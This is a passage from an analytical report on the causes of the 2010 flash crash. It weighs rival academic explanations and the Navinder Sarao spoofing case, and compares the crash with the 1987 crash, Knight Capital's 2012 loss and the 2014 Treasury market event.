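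Kirilenko and colleagues also changed how they described another result. On 6 May the fast traders' share of the aggressive selling just before price drops was 39 percent, down from 55 percent on the three days before. In 2014 they wrote that this comparison revealed "significant changes in the trading patterns" of fast traders, but in 2017 they described the behaviour on the two sets of days as "qualitatively similar". The change in shares does not count against the fast traders, since their share fell while the opportunistic traders' share rose.

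Berman reported similar behavior in the stock market. A group of 17 high-frequency firms accounted for 40 to 50 percent of the dollar volume in shares, about the same as on other days. In the 15 minutes before 2:45, they went from buying and selling aggressively in equal amounts to selling more than they bought. "HFTs did ride that wave down," he said, but they did not directly cause it. His finding need not contradict the E-mini study, because traders who always sell into a falling price will sell more on a day when the price keeps falling, even if their programs don't change.

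Ben van Vliet, a finance professor who worked with the exchange and the CFTC, went further in defending the fast traders. He told aiCIO that automated systems deserved credit for the quick recovery, because they calculated the odds without panic and bought what was cheap. But in the E-mini data, the 16 fastest accounts tended to reduce their holdings as the price rose, so little of that credit belongs to them. Fundamental buyers bought a net 110,369 contracts during the recovery, almost exactly as many as fundamental sellers sold. Many of those buyers may have used programs too, so van Vliet could still be right about automation in general.

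Both the E-mini study and the official report attribute the start of the fall to a large sale, but this is closer to one finding than two because they were not produced independently. Kirilenko worked for the CFTC in 2010, his co-authors were employees or contractors there, and the regulators based part of their account on an early draft of the study.

### Why the market could absorb so little

The $4.1 billion sale was large, but the E-mini market handled more than $250 billion that day. Several economists have therefore focused less on the sale than on why there was so little buying interest to meet it.

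Kirilenko and colleagues drew on a model by Jennifer Huang and Jiang Wang in which standing ready to trade costs money. Firms have to recover the cost of keeping people, capital and computers available, so they limit how much they will hold. These limits usually don't matter, because buyers and sellers arrive close together. But when a burst of selling exceeds everyone's limits, the price must fall far enough to persuade someone to hold more. In the model, a crash can therefore happen without bad news or a mistake if enough sellers arrive well before buyers do.

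This explanation treats the thin market as a background condition, so there is no need to choose between it and the sale. It does change what one would fix, because if the limits are normal, another sale of the same size could cause another crash on another bad afternoon, whatever settings the seller chose. The model doesn't explain why the limits were exceeded on 6 May and not during an earlier sale by the same company.

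Menkveld and Yueshen proposed a more specific weakness, that arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY may have broken down during the crash and the recovery. If arbitrageurs stop trading, SPY buyers in New York can no longer help absorb a sale of E-minis in Chicago, so the E-mini's price has to fall further to attract enough buyers there.

The account data partly conflict with this. Opportunistic traders bought about 31,000 contracts net during the fall, and Kirilenko and colleagues thought the most active of them were probably doing arbitrage between the futures and stock markets. If so, arbitrage cannot have been absent for the whole 13 minutes. It may have worked for most of that time and failed near the end, when it mattered most, which a total for the period would not show. It is also unclear whether the failure of arbitrage came before the fall or after it began. Arbitrageurs need to trust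 two prices at once, so they have good reason to stop when one is dropping several points a second. In that case, something else started the fall, and the broken link between the markets made it worse.

Vives and Cespa, the economists whose argument IESE presented, have a related theory that traders who might have bought may sell instead if they can't tell whether a price is falling because of bad news or only a shortage of buyers. They then want more liquidity as it becomes scarce, so a small shortage can grow into a large one. This fits what firms told the SEC about 6 May. Berman pointed out that Procter & Gamble was down 23 percent a minute before its low, and that about $25 million of buying at that price would have met the selling that followed. Nobody was confident enough to buy that much, and the share was down 36 percent at its low before it recovered.

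### Whether the order flow gave a warning

David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara focused less on any single sale. In *The Microstructure of the "Flash Crash"* (2011), they argued that trading had become dangerous for market makers well before 2:32, and that one of their measures had detected the danger an hour or more ahead.

The measure is called VPIN, short for volume-synchronized probability of informed trading. It is based on an old worry among market makers that the person on the other side of a trade may know something they don't. One sign of this is order flow that runs heavily in one direction. Easley and his co-authors called such order flow "toxic" and reasoned that market makers who keep losing money to it will eventually leave the market.

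To calculate VPIN, one cuts the day's trading into buckets of equal volume instead of equal time, so that a busy minute may fill several buckets and a quiet hour only one. Within each bucket one estimates how much of the volume came from buyers and how much from sellers, then takes the difference between them, ignoring its sign. VPIN is the sum of these differences over the most recent buckets, divided by their total volume:

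VPIN = (|B₁ − S₁| + |B₂ − S₂| + … + |Bₙ − Sₙ|) / (n × V)

Here B and S are the buying and selling volume in each bucket, V is the bucket's size and n is the number of buckets. For example, buying and selling might split 6,000 to 4,000 in one bucket of 10,000 contracts, 4,500 to 5,500 in the next and 2,000 to 8,000 in a third. The differences of 2,000, 1,000 and 6,000 add up to 9,000, and dividing by the total volume of 30,000 gives a VPIN of 0.3. VPIN ranges from 0, when buying and selling are equal in every bucket, to 1, when each bucket contains only buying or only selling.

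Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko tested the claim in *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2014). A warning signal is only useful if it rarely goes off, so they counted the earlier days on which VPIN had been higher than it was just before the crash. There were 71 using one version of the measure and 189 using another. They also found that VPIN reached its record only after the crash, and that much of its apparent power to predict volatility came from its link to trading volume.

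The two counts differ because they use different methods to estimate who was buying and who was selling, and the two sides argued at length over which method was right. The choice hardly affects the claim about 6 May, because even by the lower count, anyone who acted on the warning would have left the market on dozens of days when no comparable crash happened. High readings were too common to predict a crash an hour ahead, though order flow may still have been unusually one-sided that afternoon, as the falling number of bids would suggest.

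### Fast traders in later falls

One afternoon is a poor basis for a general claim about fast traders. Economists can now study other sudden price moves, including one in US government bonds on 15 October 2014 that Kirilenko and colleagues cited as a reason to stop treating the 2010 crash as a one-off.

Jonathan Brogaard and colleagues, in *High-Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements* (2018), studied many abrupt moves in individual shares on the Nasdaq exchange. They found little evidence that fast traders started the moves. On average, fast traders traded against the move, buying what slower traders were selling. When several shares moved sharply at the same moment, however, fast traders took more liquidity than they supplied. A firm with limited capital can keep buying one falling share, but not hundreds at once. This difference would help explain why people who study ordinary days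 and people who study 6 May have such different opinions of these firms.

Mario Bellia and colleagues were more critical of fast traders in *High-Frequency Trading During Flash Crashes* (2020). They examined sudden falls in French shares and found that fast traders, including firms that the exchange was rewarding for supplying liquidity, used it up when it was most needed. Slower traders bought the shares at a discount. In these cases, paying firms was not enough to keep them supplying liquidity, though people often propose paying or obliging market makers to stay in the market as a remedy after a crash.

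Both results support the 2010 and 2014 wording of the E-mini study more than the neutral wording of 2017. These firms' usual behaviour seems to make a broad, fast fall worse. Neither result shows that fast traders set off such falls, or how much smaller the drop of 6 May would have been without them.

### Which accounts conflict

Many of these explanations can be true together because they address different questions. Huang and Wang's model concerns how much the market could hold, the E-mini study concerns who traded with whom, and the regulators' main claim concerns what happened at 2:32. A large sale may have started the steep fall in a market with few bids left, and fast traders may then have deepened it by selling their small holdings into the last of those bids.

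None of these accounts explains the trades at one cent. The blog post *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing* criticized the official report for not explaining them. The regulators relied on interviews with market makers for that part of the report, and the blogger thought they had failed to back up important statements with hard facts. Most of the rival accounts use futures data, so they add little on this question.

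Nanex and the regulators disagreed less than the headlines suggested. Both held that the program sold 75,000 contracts, that fast traders bought and aggressively resold some of them, and that this reselling drove the price down. They disagreed about whether the reselling would have happened without the program. The fast traders never held more than a few thousand contracts, so they could have bought that many from other sellers that afternoon. Neither side showed whether they would have. More trading records would not settle this, because it depends on what traders would have done if the program had not run.

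Andersen and Bondarenko's dispute with the inventors of VPIN is real, and the critics have the better evidence on the narrow question of whether VPIN gave a useful warning. The disagreement over the sell program's orders is also real. Nanex maintained that all of them waited in the order book for a buyer, while Menkveld and Yueshen counted half as market orders. The difference matters because market orders would have directly helped to use up the existing bids.

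The CFTC could settle that question because its data identify the aggressive side of each trade, but outsiders cannot, because the agency ended academic access to the data after the first results of the E-mini study appeared. Kirilenko and colleagues cited a Reuters report that CME Group had prompted the decision, and wrote that other researchers were unlikely ever to validate their findings.

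## The prosecution of Navinder Sarao and the legal test of cause

On 21 April 2015, almost five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Sarao at his home in London at the request of US prosecutors. They accused him of fraud, manipulation and spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel, to mislead others about supply or demand. On the same day, the CFTC announced a civil case against him and named his trading as a cause of the crash. Its 2010 report with the SEC had not listed it as a factor.

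Sarao traded E-minis alone from a bedroom in his parents' house, but was one of the biggest traders in the contract. On 4 May 2010, two days before the crash, he traded 130,030 contracts, the fifth-highest total in the market.

### How the layering program worked

In June 2009 Sarao asked for changes to a standard trading platform, including what he called a "cancel if close function". The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015) describes the resulting program as offering thousands of contracts for sale while preventing almost anyone from buying them.

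When Sarao switched the program on, it entered four to six large sell orders, each one tick (a quarter of a point) above the last. The lowest was usually at least three ticks above the best offer, so buyers would have to buy everything offered at lower prices before reaching Sarao's orders. Whenever the market price moved, the program moved the orders to maintain their distance from it, typically within half a second. Some minutes later Sarao switched the program off and the orders disappeared.

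Shortly after noon on 4 May, for example, when the best offer was 1,172.50, the program placed four sell orders of 600 contracts each, at prices from 1,173.25 to 1,174.00. Over the next 12 minutes it moved them about 150 times, then cancelled them without selling any. Sarao ran the program 31 times that day.

Other traders could see only the total number of contracts at each of ten price levels on each side of the order book, so one person's 2,400 contracts might look like orders from many sellers. People and programs that compared offers with bids might then sell, expecting the price to fall. Sarao also sold, then bought the contracts back at a lower price. After switching off his own program, he often bought again and sold as the price recovered.

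Sarao's program had a small effect each time it ran. On average, it ran for about seven minutes and the E-mini's price dropped by more than one tick, according to figures Sarao later agreed to in the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016). By comparison, the E-mini lost roughly 200 ticks in the steepest part of the crash.

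### When Sarao switched it off

On 6 May the program ran for much longer than usual. Sarao turned it on at 12:17 Eastern time with five orders totalling 3,000 contracts, and added a sixth at about 2:13, bringing the total to 3,600. Over those hours his orders made up 20 to 29 percent of the sell side of the order book. According to the FBI's affidavit, reproduced in BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case* (2015), he cancelled them at 2:40:12.

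Sarao's program was off during the steepest fall, which lasted from about 2:41 to 2:45:28, but it had been on for the first eight minutes of the mutual fund company's sale. He also entered 135 sell orders by hand between 1:33 and 2:45, each for 188 or 289 contracts, and cancelled 132 of them before anyone bought. Some may have come during the fall. But he usually cancelled such orders within two seconds, and at that rate they were in the book for less than five of those 72 minutes in total.

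Sarao's lawyers claimed he had stopped trading an hour before the plunge, according to HuffPost UK's *Trader Accused Over Wall Street 'Flash Crash' Can Be Extradited, Judge Rules*. The prosecutors' times put the gap at less than a minute. A mix-up between Central and Eastern time, which are an hour apart, might explain the discrepancy, but this is only a guess.

The timing of the crash fits poorly with the CFTC's allegation that the price typically rebounded once Sarao turned the program off. He removed 3,600 offers from the market at 2:40:12, and the price collapsed within a minute or so. If the program helped to cause the crash, it must have done so through an effect that outlasted it, such as driving away buyers who did not return.

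### The claim that Sarao "contributed"

The CFTC (2015) announced that Sarao's activities contributed to an extreme imbalance in the order book that "contributed to market conditions that led to the Flash Crash". For this to be true, Sarao's orders had to make offers outweigh bids, the imbalance had to lead other traders to sell or to withdraw their bids, and the resulting loss of liquidity had to let the price collapse. Because the claim uses "contributed" twice, it could be true whether Sarao's share was large or trivial.

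The evidence for the start of the causal chain is good. According to the CFTC, Sarao's 3,600 offers nearly equalled the entire buy side of the order book when he cancelled them. The agency presumably meant only the ten price levels that traders can see, since the SEC adviser Berman put the total of all waiting bids at about 15,000 at that time.

The complaint makes a more cautious claim than the announcement about the last step in the causal chain. In the complaint, the CFTC alleged that the imbalance contributed to conditions that caused the E-mini to fall by 3.61 percent. The FBI affidavit places that fall between 12:17 and 2:40, so it was the slower decline before the crash. To link the loss of liquidity to the crash itself, the CFTC cited the preliminary report that it and the SEC had published in 2010.

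The government's expert was Terrence Hendershott, a business school professor at the University of California, Berkeley. Purdy (2016) summarised the evidence in *The Government of the United States of America v Navinder Singh Sarao*, the English ruling on whether to extradite Sarao. Analysts had looked at almost 400 of Sarao's trading days and found the layering technique on about 63 percent of them. Hendershott concluded that prices typically fell while the program was on and rebounded when it stopped. He also estimated statistically how imbalances in the order book affected later prices.

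Hendershott's declaration contained much less evidence about the crash. He concluded that the program had contributed to imbalances and market conditions that "the regulators say led to the liquidity deterioration" before it. Lofchie, in *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao*, objected that everyone who trades contributes to one side of the order book. He also pointed out that Hendershott took the loss of liquidity from the regulators and showed only that it came before the crash. Both criticisms are fair. Hendershott had evidence that layering could move the price, but he relied on the 2010 investigation for the most disputed part of the causal chain.

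Lofchie and the law professors Filler and Markham (2015), in *The Flash Crash Case Against Sarao*, also asked why the market had not crashed on the hundreds of other days when Sarao traded this way. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because the same trading can be harmless in a stable market and cause a crash in a fragile one. It would also clear the mutual fund company, whose earlier sale of the same size had not caused a crash. Filler and Markham's question about the mechanism was better. They asked why high-frequency traders had not learned to ignore Sarao's orders, which stayed in plain view at a constant distance from the price.

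### What the full order book showed

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) tested the claim in a draft paper, *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*. They used a record of every change to the ten visible price levels on each side of the E-mini's order book, timed to the millisecond, while the other academic studies had mostly used records of completed trades.

They first divided the number of contracts on offer by the number of contracts bid for. In the half-hour before the crash this ratio was far above its usual level, as the government had alleged. But the four price levels in the order book nearest the market looked fairly balanced, and the excess appeared from the fifth level down. Several days in late April and early May had similar imbalances, probably also because of Sarao, and the market did not crash on any of them.

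They then tested whether an imbalance predicted the next price change, using 34 days between April 2010 and August 2011:

rₜ = β₀ + β₁dₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Here r is the percentage price change over five seconds, d is the number of contracts on offer minus the number bid for in the previous five seconds, and ε is everything else that moved the price. The coefficient β₁ measures how much an imbalance affects the price. Aldrich and his co-authors scaled it to 2,400 contracts at the fourth to seventh levels, a typical use of Sarao's program.

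The estimate was −0.0135 basis points, less than a hundredth of a tick, whereas the E-mini lost nearly 500 basis points in the minutes before its low. The estimate was statistically significant only if the sample included 6 May, which could be because the program was running while something else pushed the price down. A second model, in which prices, trades and orders could all affect one another, also gave tiny effects.

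Comparing 0.0135 with 500 exaggerates the difference, because the first number covers only five seconds and Sarao left his orders in place for much longer. If the effect repeated every five seconds, it would add up to about half a tick over a seven-minute run, close to the average drop Sarao later agreed to. Over the whole run on 6 May, the effect scaled up to 3,600 contracts would be less than 35 basis points, under a tenth of the decline during those hours. The government's figures are therefore fairly consistent with those of its critics. Layering probably moved the price enough for Sarao to profit, but far too little to explain a crash directly.

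An indirect effect is harder to exclude. The estimate is an average over mostly ordinary trading, and an imbalance may matter more when few bids remain. Aldrich and his co-authors accepted that some programs might have been monitoring the deep levels of the book, and that this information might have helped to drive ordinary traders away. They wrote that such a mechanism "cannot be disproven ex-post". Nobody outside the trading firms knows what their programs were set to respond to.

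### A simulated crash and a late price feed

The same paper includes a simulated market with two high-frequency traders and a third participant, who represents everyone else and buys, sells or adds orders at random. If the price falls by two ticks in quick succession, the high-frequency traders sell to every bid at the best price and post new orders one tick lower. They do the reverse when it rises. Each run covers about 17 minutes, and a crash is a move of more than 5 percent in either direction within about a minute.

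| Ordinary traders' share of activity | Crashes in 100 runs, balanced trading | Crashes in 100 runs, with extra selling |
|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 0 | 2 |
| 50 percent | 53 | 68 |
| 10 percent | 80 | 92 |

The extra selling represents the mutual fund company's order. In this model it makes crashes more likely, but the departure of ordinary traders matters more. When ordinary traders make up half of all activity, most of the crashes would probably have happened without the extra selling, so the sale is often not a but-for cause. The model is only an illustration, since real markets do not crash in half of all 17-minute periods. It also cannot test the case against Sarao, because the simulated fast traders respond only to price changes and not to orders deep in the book.

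Aldrich and his co-authors also found a previously unreported delay in the price data for the index fund SPY. From 2:42:45, some trades made away from the exchanges reached the public feed increasingly late. Rules at the time required a label only once a trade was 90 seconds late, which happened at 2:46:18. For the three and a half minutes in between, the feed jumped between current and outdated prices. On 6 May, reported prices differed by more than 50 cents in 878 quarter-second intervals, while no other day in the sample had more than one such interval.

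Traders who saw the late prices may have distrusted the data and withdrawn, or the rapid trading may have caused the reporting delays. The researchers left both possibilities open. The late prices cannot have started the steep fall, which was already under way at 2:42:45, but they could have amplified it.

Overall, they supported the official report: they considered an unsettled market and the large sale enough to explain the crash without Sarao. They compared that day with 9 August 2011, another tense day with even more order traffic, when trading stayed orderly. One such day is weak evidence that the sale made the difference, but it suggests that tension and heavy traffic alone were not enough to cause the crash.

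### Contribution, foreseeability and intent

Sarao's orders contributed to the crash if they added, even slightly, to something that helped cause it. This is a weaker claim than saying they were a but-for cause. The crash was foreseeable if someone in his position could reasonably have expected it, and he intended it only if he was trying to cause it.

There is good evidence that Sarao contributed to the imbalance. It is uncertain whether that imbalance contributed to the crash, and no one has shown that his orders were a but-for cause. Aldrich and his co-authors argued that he couldn't have foreseen the crash, since he had traded this way on many days and nothing remotely similar had happened. They added that the government never alleged that he meant to cause a disruption on that scale. He made $879,018 on 6 May, almost the same as the $876,823 he had made two days earlier.

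Cause and intent also matter in US law, but the charges against Sarao concerned much smaller events than the crash. According to Filler and Markham, to establish price manipulation under the older law that applied in May 2010, the CFTC must prove that the trader could influence the price, specifically intended to create an artificial one, and caused an artificial price that actually occurred. A price that is one tick too low for a few minutes can be enough. A court can therefore find that someone manipulated the market on 6 May without deciding why it crashed.

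Proving spoofing requires even less, because the statute defines it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution" and does not require the price to move. The ban took effect in July 2011, and the spoofing violation in Sarao's civil case covers only the period after that.

Intent matters because traders constantly cancel orders for legitimate reasons. Traders on the Chicago exchange cancel perhaps 99 percent of their orders. In *Sarao v The Government of the United States of America*, heard in the High Court in London, Gross (2016) based the distinction on the trader's intent when placing the order. A trader may offer contracts in good faith and later change their mind, but may not make an offer that they never intend anyone to accept. Filler and Markham had expected intent to be hard to prove, and Sarao had told a British regulator that his orders were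 always at risk. But the September 2015 indictment quoted emails from early 2009 in which he told a programmer that he wanted to "spoof" the market down and complained of "getting hit on my spoofs all the time".

Sarao's extradition depended little on whether he caused the crash. Lawrence Harris, a finance professor who testified for Sarao, blamed the crash mainly on the mutual fund company's order and said that Sarao's orders could not compel anyone to trade. A false signal can still lead people to sell by choice. Purdy agreed that the crash "cannot on any view be laid wholly or mostly at Navinder Sarao's door", a finding that Gross quoted on appeal. Purdy sent the case forward anyway, noting that the crash occurred on only one of the more than 400 days at issue. On appeal, the US government maintained that Sarao was spoofing that day "whether or not he caused or contributed to the flash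 crash".

### The plea, the consent order and the sentence

Sarao pleaded guilty in Chicago on 9 November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud (CFTC, 2016). He had originally faced 22 counts. He admitted illicit gains of at least $12.8 million, NDTV reported. He also settled the civil case, so no trial tested Hendershott's evidence against Harris's.

In the civil settlement, Sarao admitted that he had manipulated the E-mini on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010. In the consent order, the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois found that his actions that day "contributed to an extreme order book imbalance". The court cited the 2010 preliminary report, written before anyone had accused Sarao, for the rest of the causal chain, in which an imbalance led to a loss of liquidity and so to the crash.

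He also admitted every allegation in the original complaint and promised not to deny any of them in public, so his later silence about the crash is not evidence of what caused it.

The financial penalties did not depend on the crash either. Sarao had to give up $12,871,587.26, the exact sum of the profits that the court listed for three of his spoofing techniques from 2010 onwards, and pay a fine of twice that amount. Neither figure includes what other investors lost on 6 May. The order also permanently banned him from trading futures.

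Sentencing could have reopened the question of whether Sarao caused the crash. Aldrich and his co-authors had pointed out that loss under the federal sentencing guidelines for fraud includes "the reasonably foreseeable pecuniary harm that resulted from the offense". If a judge had attributed the crash to Sarao and found it foreseeable, the loss counted against him could have been enormous.

In January 2020 Judge Virginia Kendall sentenced Sarao to a year of home detention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing*. Prosecutors had asked for no prison time beyond the four months he had already spent in a London jail, citing his help with other cases, his early confession and a diagnosis of Asperger's syndrome. Kendall told him that his actions had "contributed to abusing the integrity of the market", a harm that spoofing does whether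 or not the market crashes.

Whether spoofing helped to cause the crash still matters for policy. If it did, prosecutions may help prevent another. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin accepted that prosecuting manipulation has a place, but worried that regulators would treat it as a substitute for changing how markets work. If they are right that the crash could have happened without Sarao, banning him from trading did little to prevent another crash.

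## Why some explanations are accepted and others stay disputed

A causal explanation is settled for a particular group when that group treats the question as closed. Regulators, courts, researchers and the public have different standards, so an explanation can be settled for one group and still open for another.

Regulators need an explanation good enough to act on. The CFTC and SEC closed their inquiry into the 2010 crash that September, though the CFTC named Sarao's trading as another cause almost five years later. A court decides whether the facts fit a charge, and Sarao's guilty plea ended his case before the evidence about the crash was tested in court. Researchers never finally close the question, because anyone with new data or a better method can reopen it. In the press, popular books and ordinary conversation, people tend to settle on the version repeated most often. That version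 can be wrong, like the typing error widely blamed on the evening of the crash.

Sociologists of technology call the end of such an argument closure. *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), by Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, introduced the idea to the study of technology, using the early bicycle as its main example. Different groups saw different problems in the same machine, and the argument over a design ended when the groups that mattered believed their problem had gone away. Sometimes persuasion was enough, such as an advertisement declaring a risky high-wheeled bicycle almost perfectly safe. In other cases, people came to see a design as solving a different problem. Inventors offered the air-filled tyre as a cure for vibration, which racing cyclists didn't much mind. Once riders with air tyres began winning races, cyclists saw the tyre as a way to go faster, and the objections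 stopped.

The response to the market crash of 6 May 2010 was similar to the tyre case. Regulators could work out how to stop shares trading at one cent without settling the much harder question of why the market fell.

### How the 2010 crash became an emblem

In *High-frequency Trading, Algorithmic Finance, and the Flash Crash* (2016), the sociologist Christian Borch describes how people use the crash in arguments about trading. Some cite it to illustrate how high-speed trading works, but more often people cite it as an example of programs running out of control. Borch is critical of claims about the crash's impact. He argues that it still attracts so much attention because the story evokes two familiar fears, one of technology and one of herding, in which people stop judging for themselves and follow the crowd.

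According to Limn's *Cool Trading*, promoters of automated trading often justify it by saying that calm, rational machines replace emotional people who panic and herd. A crash in which the machines seemed to panic made an unusually good story because it contradicted this claim.

In *No-Brainer*, Rosalie Genova observes that public discussion treated the crash as a crisis of automation that human judgment might have prevented, although the point of automating had been to avoid errors of human judgment. But even though she was studying how the story was framed, she presents a contested explanation of the crash, "runaway price signaling" between algorithms, as fact.

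The emblem leaves out much of the record, including human decisions. People at the mutual fund company chose to hedge and chose the program, and staff at share-trading firms decided whether to switch their systems back on. Herding is also a doubtful description of the fast traders' behavior, because two programs that both sell when bids run out will act alike without either copying the other. Borch's argument explains why a version of events spreads, but not whether it is true, since a familiar fear can sometimes be justified.

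### October 1987 and portfolio insurance

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by 22.6 percent, still its largest one-day percentage fall. President Reagan appointed a task force under Nicholas Brady and gave it 60 days to find out what happened and why.

The Brady report, by the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), separates the triggers from the selling that followed. The triggers were an unexpectedly large trade deficit, which pushed up interest rates, and a tax proposal that hit the shares of takeover candidates. Falling prices then set off "mechanical, price-insensitive selling" by institutions using portfolio insurance and by a few mutual funds whose investors wanted their money back. Other traders expected this selling and sold ahead of it, which pushed prices down further and set off more mechanical selling.

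Portfolio insurance is a rule for selling shares as prices fall, to keep a fund from dropping below a chosen floor. In a simple version, a fund worth $100 million with a floor of $90 million keeps four times the difference, or $40 million, in shares and the rest in cash. If shares fall 10 percent, the fund is worth $96 million. Four times the new difference is $24 million, but the fund still has $36 million in shares, so it sells $12 million. One fund can do this easily, but when many funds follow the rule, each fund's sales lower prices and trigger more sales by the others.

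The task force had transaction records to support its account. On 19 October, three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares, and three sold futures equivalent to another $2.8 billion. The task force thought such strategies had relied on an "illusion of liquidity", since the market could absorb a few of these sellers but not all of them at once.

The task force also had a weaker argument for blaming the market's mechanisms, which was that shares lost about $1 trillion in value during the four-day fall even though only 3 percent of US shares changed hands. But prices can drop a long way on very little trading if everyone changes their mind together. If a company's only factory burns down overnight, the first trade in the morning will be at a much lower price. The task force's name and instructions also focused it on mechanisms. It wrote that its job was to explain how the initial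 pressure became a crash, "whatever the causes" of that pressure.

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the index futures traded, had already published its own inquiry on 22 December. In it, the economists Merton Miller, Burton Malkiel and Myron Scholes and the lawyer John Hawke concluded that futures trading and portfolio insurance had not caused the crash, and that a wave of selling had reached the stock and futures markets at about the same time. Culp, an analyst at a free-market institute in Washington, cited the inquiry to argue that Brady's proposals would make matters worse. In 2010, the exchange's owner again rejected an explanation that blamed futures trading.

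The Chicago side had serious arguments. The economist Richard Roll pointed out in 1988 that share prices had fallen around the world, including in countries with little or no portfolio insurance. A market could therefore fall a long way without it, but selling by portfolio insurers could still have deepened the US fall. Allan Kleidon of Stanford argued that part of the strange gap between futures and share prices arose because the published index included old prices for shares that hadn't traded recently.

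Other bodies blamed a wider range of causes. Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), blamed a combination of economic, political, psychological and trading factors, according to a summary of its *Financial Markets* (1988). The SEC's staff also found that no single factor was responsible for the size of the fall.

Joseph Grundfest, an SEC commissioner who later co-wrote the order-book study of the Sarao case, compiled a reading list for the first anniversary of the 1987 crash. *October 19* (Grundfest, 1988) listed nine government reports and four by exchanges or the dealers' association. He attached an article in which the law professor Roberta Karmel compared the reports to *Rashomon*, Akira Kurosawa's film about four witnesses who give incompatible accounts of a crime. Karmel found "little dispute concerning the bare facts" but considerable disagreement about causes and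 remedies. Herself a director of the New York Stock Exchange, she called all the studies biased but added that this "does not make any of them wrong".

Researchers continued to disagree. A decade after the 1987 crash, the investment manager Bruce Jacobs was still making the case against portfolio insurance, in a manuscript of more than 400 pages. In excerpts published as *Crash Showed Danger of Insured Assets* (1997), he warned that similar strategies were still in use.

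In *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie examined the 1987 crash, drawing on interviews with people who had designed and used portfolio insurance. He thought it plausible that their selling had made the crash worse but did not think anyone could prove it. He was mainly interested in what the episode meant for the underlying theory. Portfolio insurance came from a model of option prices that assumes prices move smoothly and people can always trade. If widespread use of the technique helped cause a sudden drop in which people couldn't trade, then using the model made the market less like the model. MacKenzie called this effect counterperformativity.

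### Knight Capital and the eighth server

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest US share-trading firms, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. It never recovered, and a competitor soon bought it.

The SEC's order of October 2013 traces Knight's loss to an update of the software that sent its orders to the exchanges. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left the code in place. A technician then missed one of the firm's eight servers when copying over the new software.

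When the market opened, orders carrying the flag reached all eight servers. Seven handled them properly, but the eighth started Power Peg, which broke each customer's order into small pieces and kept sending them out. Knight had moved the part of the program that counted completed trades in 2005, so Power Peg no longer stopped once an order was filled. It made more than four million trades from 212 customer orders. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven good servers, which then began running Power Peg too.

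An account can evidently be settled even when it has many but-for causes, as the account of Knight's loss does. The loss would not have happened if Knight had deleted the old code, chosen a new flag, checked the eighth server or capped its total position. Before the market opened, an internal system had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, and nobody acted on them.

The SEC mainly blamed Knight's missing controls, writing in its order that without them speed can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event" (quoted in Min and Borch, 2022, *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*). It charged Knight under a rule on brokers' risk controls that it had adopted in November 2010. Knight paid $12 million without admitting or denying the findings, and hardly anyone has offered a rival explanation since. Because Knight settled, no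 court tested the SEC's account, but outsiders kept arguing about the case against Sarao, which no court tested either.

### The Treasury market on 15 October 2014

Between 9:33 and 9:45 that morning, the price of ten-year US government bonds rose sharply and then fell back. The yield, which moves opposite to the price, fell by 0.16 percentage points and recovered, a very large move for twelve minutes in one of the world's most heavily traded markets. No important news came out during that time.

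In July 2015, staff from the Treasury, the Federal Reserve Board, the New York Fed, the SEC and the CFTC published a joint report using detailed trading records from the main futures and bond platforms. They found that weak retail sales figures had unsettled the market an hour before the sharp move, that the number of waiting orders had dropped before it, and that automated trading firms did more than half of the trading. Those firms had kept quoting prices but for smaller amounts, while some banks quoted much worse prices or briefly withdrew. These findings did not seem to them enough to explain the move, and they named no single cause.

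The report provoked much less argument than the one on 2010. It accused no one, and the people who lost money that day had no obvious party to blame. Officials and many researchers accept the description of those twelve minutes, but the cause remains unresolved.

### Testing the reasons for the difference

| Incident | Firms involved | Detailed records | Can anyone repeat it? | Who stood to lose from a finding |
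|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1987 | Many | Spread across exchanges and regulators | No | Exchanges, portfolio insurers, rival regulators |
| 6 May 2010 | Many | Good for futures, scattered for shares | No | The seller, its broker, fast traders, exchanges |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Mainly one | Held by the firm and open to the SEC | Largely, by running the old code | Knight, which had already lost far more |
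| Treasury market, 2014 | Many | Good | No | Nobody in particular |

Knight differs from the others in nearly every column, so the table can't show which difference matters. Looking inside the cases helps more.

Good records don't guarantee an agreed explanation. The CFTC could identify the buyer and seller in every E-mini trade on 6 May 2010, and the five agencies that investigated the 2014 Treasury market event had similar data for Treasury futures, but neither event has an agreed cause. Records do settle smaller questions, such as whether somebody typed the wrong number. Access to them also affects who can join the argument, since outsiders can't see the CFTC's trade data.

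An explanation can be accepted even when many firms were involved, so the number of firms may matter less than it seems to. Thousands of traders took part in the collapse of individual shares in the 2010 crash, but nobody seriously disputes how Accenture came to trade at one cent. Once only placeholder bids were left, the exchanges' matching rules produced that price, and anyone with a list of orders can check this step. People disagree about why the real bids had disappeared, because that depended on what people at many firms feared and decided.

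Explanations that people can test by repetition tend to get settled, even when many firms were involved, while those that depend on how other people would have acted stay open. In the Knight Capital case, engineers can run the old code again and watch it misbehave. They can't recreate the decisions of the other traders who dealt with Knight that morning, but the SEC didn't need to predict those decisions to explain the firm's loss.

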